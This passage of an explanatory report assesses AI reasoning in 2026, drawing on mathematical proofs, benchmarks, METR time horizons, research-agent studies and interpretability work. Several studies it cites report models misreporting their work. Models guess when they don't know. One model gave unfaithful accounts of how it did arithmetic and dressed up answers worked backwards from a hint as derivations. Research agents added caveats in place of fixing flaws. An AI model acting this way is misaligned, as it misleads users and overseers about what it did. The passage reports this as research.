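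A less famous result in the same paper is better evidence for the recombination argument. One model solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, so length can't explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the river puzzle was rarer on the web, which seems plausible given how often programming courses use the Tower of Hanoi. The models of early 2025 probably depended heavily on familiarity. But the strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable, so the dispute is now mostly useful for learning how to interpret models' failures.

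Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the strict version of the argument, that current methods can only recombine known ideas. For example, OpenAI's system proved that five colours are not enough to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had expected a clever search for a larger version of an earlier construction, but the proof took an entirely different approach. It started from measurable colourings, a well-behaved kind that mathematicians already knew, and introduced a weaker form of them to reach a conclusion about all colourings. The proof therefore combined known ideas with a new one, as good human proofs do.

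Another result contradicted what the training data would have suggested. OpenAI's system found a faster way to multiply large integers. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) says mathematicians widely believed that the speed it beat was the best possible. By late November, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was describing dozens of great open problems being solved, in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

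A weaker claim, that models get worse faster than people do as tasks move away from the models' training data, is still open. Mathematics is not a strong test of this claim, because a system can practise on endless problems and check its own answers.

### Learning that stops after training

A new employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake, and after a year knows a lot about the job that nobody wrote down. A language model doesn't improve in this way because its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, stay fixed once training ends. Lin distinguishes the knowledge in the weights from two other kinds of memory: the context, which is the text the model can read during a task, and external storage, such as a file of notes the system can search. A system can seem to have learned from a conversation because it can reread the text, even though its weights haven't changed.

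According to The Decoder, a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) counts the lack of continuous learning among the fundamental shortcomings of current AI. It also mentions weak long-term planning and the lack of structured memory for past events. Genewein and colleagues likewise list continual learning among the things current methods still lack. Further training is an obvious remedy, but it can damage skills the network already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

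Notes and longer contexts partly make up for this. A system can record that a client prefers short reports and look it up next time. The judgement that an experienced editor or engineer develops is much harder to write down, and notes may never replace practice for this kind of skill. Developers can also train the next model on records of the previous one's work, but then the learning has to wait for the next training run, and one person's experience is mixed with millions of others'.

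Models also need far more data than people. On a common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens. Genewein and colleagues mention filtered text collections of three trillion tokens, roughly 20,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also see, touch and experiment, and start with a brain shaped by evolution, but even a large correction for these differences would leave a very large gap.

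Learning inefficiently doesn't limit what a system can eventually learn if it has enough data. Genewein and colleagues report an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. This method works best where a simulation or test can supply feedback. Work such as choosing a ten-year research programme has no comparable supply of examples, because each example takes ten years and the result may still be ambiguous. People learn something from a handful of such cases, so a system that needs thousands could remain behind them for a long time.

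### Why "is scale enough?" is badly posed

Whether scale is enough depends, even in theory, on what one scales. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) compares several ways of enlarging a transformer. With a fixed number of layers, a wider transformer almost certainly stays within TC⁰ unless its width grows at an impractical rate. Letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length probably takes it beyond TC⁰. Adding the same number of written reasoning steps instead does not, although a larger number would.

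It is harder to say which methods count as "current". Genewein and colleagues describe current methods as training on human data, further tuning, fixed weights and extra computation during use. They report "relatively broad consensus" that this combination is not sufficient for human-level AGI. They still think AGI may be within reach in a decade or less, because they distinguish evolutions of the paradigm from shifts away from it. Evolutions include continual learning, much longer working memory, and better training for systems that act in changing environments. Large research communities already work on all of these with the most capable models. Shifts are more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or way of training, and Genewein and colleagues expect them mainly if the evolutions stop producing progress.

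The line between an evolution and a shift is blurry. Genewein and colleagues count Mamba, an architecture that could replace the transformer's attention, as an evolution, though others could reasonably call it a shift. They also mention models of how the world works under both headings. The distinction still matters for planning. If evolutions are enough, extrapolating recent progress is a reasonable way to forecast. If a shift is necessary, there is no trend to extrapolate, and human-level reasoning could arrive late, or surprisingly early, particularly if AI systems help to find the new paradigm.

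The most quoted evidence on this question is the AAAI survey of 2025, in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to AAAI (2025), about 20% of the 475 respondents were students, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may come from a smaller, self-selected group. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body.

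The survey's question also leaves unclear whether adding continual learning to a transformer would count as scaling up a current approach. The report appeared in March 2025, when models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length were only months old. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would need to make up at least half of the techniques used to reach human-level reasoning. Many respondents evidently expected a substantial change of method, but the survey cannot show how many would still expect one after the results of 2026.

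### Which arguments show a limit

Only the argument about fixed computation includes a proof of a limit. The proof applies to transformers that answer in one pass, and parts of it depend on unproved assumptions about TC⁰. In theory, letting the model write intermediate steps removes the limit. The proof is therefore no reason to think that current methods must stop short of human-level reasoning.

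The argument from accumulating errors is wrong as a general claim, because systems can check and repair their work. The strict claim that models can only recombine their training data is also wrong, as the proofs of 2026 show. Weaker versions of both claims could still be true of open-ended tasks, and only testing can show whether they are.

Fixed weights and the need for huge amounts of data are engineering gaps. No theorem implies that they are permanent, but such gaps can persist for decades, so the lack of a known limit is not evidence that current methods will succeed. The gaps matter most in open-ended work, where feedback is slow, examples are few and there is often no reliable way to check the answer.

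## What can AI systems reason through now, and where do they still fail?

No theorem rules out human-level reasoning by current methods, so the best evidence is what AI systems can do. By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, yet the best system still failed on more than half of a set of ordinary freelance projects.

### Problems with checkable answers

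On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In a unique game, each variable gets one label from a fixed list. Each rule links two variables, and any label for one of them allows exactly one label for the other. If some labelling obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each label for one variable and following the rules from there. This method fails when even the best labelling violates a few rules. The conjecture was that, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to tell games where some labelling obeys nearly every rule from games where no labelling obeys more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

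The proof settles many practical-looking questions. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

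A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to $x$ stays within roughly $\sqrt{x}$ of a simple estimate.

Software, like mathematics, has clear checks. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. Another system found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give a local user extra privileges, confirmed them and drafted repairs. In both cases, running the software shows a good deal about whether the work succeeded.

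A list of famous successes doesn't show how often AI systems succeed, because it leaves out the problems they failed to solve. P versus NP, for example, was still open in early December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). Benchmarks are better in this respect because they test every system on the same problems.

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. Each problem requires a definite answer that a program can check, but not a proof. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated,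 meaning it could no longer distinguish the best models.

ARC-AGI-3 requires much less knowledge. It puts the solver into small games without instructions, so the solver has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the solver uses compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

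This result is harder to attribute to familiarity with the training data, because the games are meant to be new to the solver. But the 30-point gap between Astra's two scores came from the setup, not the model. A standard test can therefore understate what a developer gets out of its own system, and a score on an adapted test partly reflects the human effort that went into the adaptation.

### How long a task can AI complete?

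A percentage on a benchmark is hard to translate into work. METR's time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful unit: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it after timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of mostly software tasks. They then ran models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the successes and failures. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

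$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half.

The 50% figure can mislead anyone who needs reliable work. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success, but only 25 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

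The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. A model may take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a person ten hours, or it may run for days and fail.

AI systems' time horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes by January 2026, according to AXRP's interview with a METR researcher, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR changed its tasks between these measurements, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

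Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, had already found growth at about that rate, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

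The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the task times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. An error of that size matters less for planning than it seems, because a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress at the November growth rate.

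If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than the recorded times, and METR's estimate of how fast horizons are growing would also be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Measurement is also getting expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so testing stronger models required longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Measurements of longer time horizons will therefore probably rely more on estimates of how long tasks would take people, and less on timing people as they do them.

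### Work that resembles a job

Most professional work has no answer key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

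FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an AI's code changes on whether the people who maintain the software would accept them. Earlier coding benchmarks mostly ran automatic tests, which a change can pass even if it is so badly written, or fits so poorly with the rest of the program, that maintainers would refuse it. A March 2026 research note in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Fable 5.2 had the best FrontierCode score in Anthropic's comparison, 49.1%.

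In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Results within one company can vary just as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform on the company's internal research tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Software is supposed to be AI's strongest area, so performance evidently depends on more than whether a result can be checked. A large AI company's inference code probably has many dependencies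 and unwritten conventions that a self-contained benchmark task leaves out.

Models also often answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly, so a model that always admitted ignorance would score zero. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

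Suppose two models, one with a 59% rate and the other with a 4% rate, each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first also gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its answers are wrong. Fewer than 3% of the second model's answers are wrong. A model can lower its rate by declining questions it could have answered correctly, so the rate is best read alongside the number of correct answers. Still, the wide spread in rates among leading models suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train and configure them, and isn't a fixed property of current methods.

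Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, notes that 70% accuracy can describe an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, or one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on any task. A company can give the first agent the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people, but someone has to check everything the second agent does. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured consistency and three other aspects of reliability, including whether an agent can tell that it has made a mistake. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

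### A growing chasm or a closing lag?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid, but doubt that we can infer much from it about open-ended work such as research. The competing view is that open-ended ability will arrive later, with each generation of models closing more of the gap. The forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, in which AI can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, depend on something like this second view being right.

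A plausible mechanism for the chasm view is that reinforcement learning works best where scoring is easy and automatic. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

The most direct evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two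 and one out of six overall, both clear rejections.

The logs are more informative than the grades. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. They therefore failed despite having both the criticism and the resources to start again.

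The study can't establish a general rate of failure, because it looked at only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup and saw nearly all the same faults, so a quirk of the first setup is less likely to have caused them. The study shows a large gap in models from the middle of 2026, but it has no earlier measurement to compare with, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

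Trends on judged tasks give the lag view some support. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. METR asks models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful.

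Scores rose more on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which has verifiable answers, than on the Remote Labor Index, which tests open-ended work. Both started at 5% or less, and they ended 56 points apart. But a widening gap between two percentages is weak evidence of a fundamental divide between the two kinds of task, because a constant delay would produce one too. For example, if scores on both kinds of task followed the same S-shaped curve, with open-ended tasks exactly one year behind, the gap would widen for a while even though the delay stayed the same.

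| Time | Verifiable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.7% | 0.2% | 4.5 |
| After 1 year | 50% | 4.7% | 45.3 |
| After 2 years | 95.3% | 50% | 45.3 |
| After 3 years | 99.8% | 95.3% | 4.5 |

The gap grows tenfold in the first year, peaks at about 64 points half a year later and then almost disappears, although the delay never changes. Scores near 98% on FrontierMath and near 41% on the Remote Labor Index would roughly match the third row, but they would fit equally well if the Remote Labor Index score stalled at 50%.

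Time horizons avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used them to compare benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam's figures imply that the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes on METR's tasks in August 2025, so by this measure performance on real work was more than a year behind performance on the benchmark. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate.

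Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. This is the best available evidence that the gap, already large, is growing. But it covers only four months at one company, and Naam extrapolated the benchmark side of the comparison from an index of general capabilities instead of taking it from METR's measurements.

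The choice of 80% success also matters a lot. One objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. Suppose GPT-5's curve holds for 85% of tasks and the other 15% are impossible at any length. The 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to 88, but the 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to under 5. A few impossible tasks can make a capable system look very weak at 80%. OpenAI's own results look somewhat like this. Agents completed nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, yet fell below 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes. This curve is much flatter than GPT-5's on METR's tasks, which suggests that many failures at OpenAI had little to do with task length.

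Part of the disagreement comes from treating "open-ended" as one property. A freelance project has a client, a brief and an agreed end product, and only the quality of the result needs judgement. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent also had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon a plan. The steep rise on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI can improve quickly at work whose quality people have to judge. It is much weaker evidence about work in which choosing the goal is part of the job, and the chasm view remains quite plausible for that kind of work.

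### The result that would separate the two readings

A decisive test would measure how fast the horizon on open-ended tasks doubles. Researchers would run several generations of models on tasks in which the solver has to choose the approach, time professionals on the same tasks, and have experts grade the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. If the open-ended horizon doubles more slowly than the horizon on verifiable tasks, the lag between them is growing. If both double at the same rate, the lag is constant, and if the open-ended horizon doubles faster, the lag is shrinking.

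A year would be enough to see a difference. Suppose the verifiable horizon starts out 33 times as long as the open-ended one and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. After a year, the ratio would be about 100 if the open-ended horizon doubles every 7 months, or about 12 if it doubles every 2.5 months. Those outcomes differ by a factor of eight, much more than the errors ErnestScribbler found in the horizons themselves.

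Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would be a cheaper substitute, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to do so regularly with newer models. If a later model, given the same six days and budget, abandoned failing designs and produced papers that the original authors would accept on most of a dozen new questions, that would be hard to reconcile with a growing chasm. If two or three more generations finish the engineering faster but still score one or two out of six, the lag view would be much harder to defend.

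The repeats would need better records than most studies of this kind keep. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which sets out a method for testing agents on long real-world tasks, finds that almost all earlier studies lacked something important. Some didn't clearly define what they were measuring, and others didn't document human help, publish logs or report cost together with performance. Without those records, nobody can tell whether a better result came from a better model, a larger budget or human help.

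The questions would also have to be new each time. If developers can train against a fixed set of open-ended tasks and their graders, high scores may show only that the developers have made those tasks verifiable. New questions require new experts, and each grading takes days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

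## Do AI systems think in human-like ways?

The AI research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in a way that many PhD supervisors would recognise. They gave up their ambitious aims early and answered criticism by adding caveats. But an AI system can make a familiar mistake for an unfamiliar reason, so this doesn't show that the agents think like people. "Human-like" has at least four senses:

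- Behaviour: the system gives the answers that people give, including the wrong ones.
- Internal concepts: it sorts the world into the categories that people use.
- Problem-solving steps: it reaches its answers by the routes that people take.
- Motives: it pursues the kinds of aims that people have, and carries them into new situations as a person would.

Keller and Eisenmann describe the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two systems can solve the same problem by different procedures, so getting the same answers doesn't show that they follow the same steps. Different hardware can also run the same procedure, so the difference between computer chips and neurons doesn't rule out a shared procedure. Lin treats the belief that language models think like humans and the belief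 that they understand nothing as parts of the same misconception. Both beliefs give a single answer to several separate questions.

### Do models make the mistakes people make?

People often accept invalid arguments because they believe the conclusion, and reject valid arguments whose conclusions sound false. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on logic. For example, people may accept the argument "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore cars have engines." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since things without engines might need oil too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that Lampinen and colleagues found content effects in language models too, both in syllogisms (two-premise arguments like this one) and in a puzzle about testing a rule.

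The effect of belief on logical reasoning is much weaker in better models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was under 2 points for the best models and as much as 46.9 points for weaker ones.

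The large figures may overstate the resemblance to people. Half of the syllogisms used made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers grouped these with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points. The small figures for the best models are more reliable, because a model with a strong habit of rejecting arguments couldn't do well on both groups.

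Some human-like errors appeared in one generation of models and mostly disappeared in the next. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) tested models on 200 trick questions, newly worded so that the models could not repeat memorised answers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The tempting answer for the price of the rice cooker is $160, but the correct answer is $80. Small early models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 87% of the 150 mathematical questions. Its successors, ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered 79.5% and 97% of all 200 questions correctly.

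Hagendorff and Fabi think the newer models probably improved because their training taught them to work through problems in steps. People who stop to work out the answer also get it right, so GPT-4's success doesn't show that it thinks differently from a careful person. But correct answers make these questions less useful for judging whether a model thinks like a person, because a calculator would give the same answers as a careful person.

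Other biases don't follow this pattern. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail known to sway people. The models showed anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. On four of the other five biases, all seven models leaned the opposite way from people. One of these was escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a failing project after investing in it. With just five decisions per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss. Training text contains many warnings about these biases, so the models may have overcorrected, but the study did not test this.

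An AI system can also give the same correct answer as a person but reach it differently. In a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has not looked inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe experiments in which GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the character would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Later work found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that the character could see through the bag. The model could apparently represent a belief, but failed to infer that someone holding a transparent bag can see what is in it.

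Researchers can also train a model to imitate human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) did this in *Centaur*, using Psych-101, a broad collection of results from psychology experiments. They wanted one model that could predict human behaviour in any domain, as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and could model data unrelated to cognition equally well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system with real cognition and one without it could produce the same outputs. These criticisms seem right about what Centaur explains, though it could still be useful for predicting what people will do. Centaur is also poor evidence about other AI systems, because their developers did not train them to match these choices.

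The broadest comparison covers models without that special training. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 through 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or where a moving object will go. They measured fit by $R^2$, the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also compared one half of the human participants with the other half to estimate how high a score could reasonably be.

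| Material | Best model's fit to people | Fit between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models matched people more closely, but they improved much more slowly on this than on mathematics and coding tests. Repeated runs of one model also gave nearly the same answer, so they varied less than people do.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that models score low because they reason better than people. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Eleven experiments are too few to settle the question, but many of the others have no correct answer, so a model could not outperform people on them.

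### Do models sort the world as people do?

To compare a model's concepts with people's, researchers look at the patterns of activity inside the model. They might ask people to rate how similar a dog, a wolf and a car are, then measure the distances between the model's patterns for the same three words. If dog and wolf are close together and car is far from both, the distances match people's ratings. With hundreds of items, researchers correlate the table of human ratings with the table of distances.

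Brain recordings allow a similar comparison. Researchers record the brain activity of people reading sentences, then fit a formula that predicts this activity from the model's activity on the same sentences. They then test the formula on new sentences.

A good match shows that the two systems arrange these items similarly, but not that they use the arrangement for the same purpose. Dogs and wolves have a lot in common, so any system that learned enough facts about animals would probably place them close together. A flexible formula can also predict brain activity using only part of the model's activity, and the rest might be very different from the brain's.

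*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reviews the hypothesis that AI models converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. When later researchers corrected for the effect of model size on the similarity measures, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, but different models still placed the same items close together. The paper also describes a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match human brain responses. If this is right, some of the match between AI models and brains comes from what many learning systems have in common rather than from anything distinctively human.

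Changing a pattern inside a model and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of how the model works than correlation does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated a pattern for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". At least in this case, the model used a concept that people would recognise, in the role they would give it.

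But researchers usually start with a human concept, such as deception or refusal, and search for a matching pattern, so they mostly find human concepts. Patterns that come from human text may also be easier to interpret than those a model develops later in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this a streetlight effect, after the person who searches for lost keys only where the light is good. A long list of human concepts found inside models therefore doesn't show what share of a model's concepts are human.

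Pierucci and colleagues focus on what the list might be missing. They call a distinction a "xeno-representation" if a model uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. They argue, partly by counting, that such distinctions are possible. Finite descriptions can be numbered one by one, but an idealised model's internal states have too many possible properties to number this way, so most of those properties have no finite description.

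This argument is weaker than it sounds. It applies equally to the idealised states of a brain or a thermostat. Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of possible states, and every property of those states has a finite description, though it may be far too long for anyone to read. Counting also can't show that a trained model uses any of the indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether it does as a question for experiments.

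A good experiment would look for a pattern that reliably changes a model's behaviour but that no human description captures. One existing method translates a model's internal activity into words, then tries to reconstruct the activity from the words alone. Whatever it can't reconstruct might be alien, or it might be ordinary detail that didn't fit into a short description. People might also be able to learn a distinction they have no name for. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can see the difference once someone points it out.

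### How does a model add 36 and 59?

Problem-solving steps are harder to study than answers, because researchers have to follow how one internal pattern influences the next. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model used two routes in parallel:

1. One route made a rough estimate of the total, somewhere near 92.
2. The other looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
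3. The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true total to lead to the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The last-digit route does affect the result. In a related example, when the researchers replaced the pattern for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8.

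When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum.

Parts of this process resemble human thinking. Many people know that 6 plus 9 is 15 without working it out, and can estimate a total at a glance. People also often misreport how they reached an answer, so an inaccurate explanation isn't evidence that a system thinks differently from humans. But few people add by running an estimate and a last-digit calculation at the same time, and people who describe carrying the 1 have usually added that way at some point.

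On other tasks, Claude's steps were more like a person's. When it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a pattern representing "rabbit" became active before it started the second line, and it then wrote the line to end in that word. When researchers suppressed this pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. Given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and presented the result as a derivation, as a student might.

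The mechanism behind content effects in models may also resemble the one in humans. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues that traced how models judge syllogisms. The models had learned a way of reasoning that worked for any subject, but their knowledge about the world was entangled with it. Psychologists describe the human error in roughly the same way, as belief interfering with logic.

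These examples don't justify general conclusions about how models reason. Even on short prompts, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and people needed several hours to analyse a few dozen words. The reasoning that newer models write out before answering often reads like a person's, but the addition example shows why a readable account may not describe what happened inside the model.

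### Does training pick out a human-like character?

Here, an AI system's motives are the aims that best predict what it will do, whether or not it feels anything. Lin warns against treating fluent writing as evidence of desires, so the useful evidence comes from how a system behaves when circumstances change.

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out the persona selection model, an account of where such aims come from. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a language model has to represent what the characters or writers want and believe, so by the end of its initial training it can play a huge range of characters. Further training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. On this account, the best way to predict an AI assistant's behavior is to ask what that character would do.

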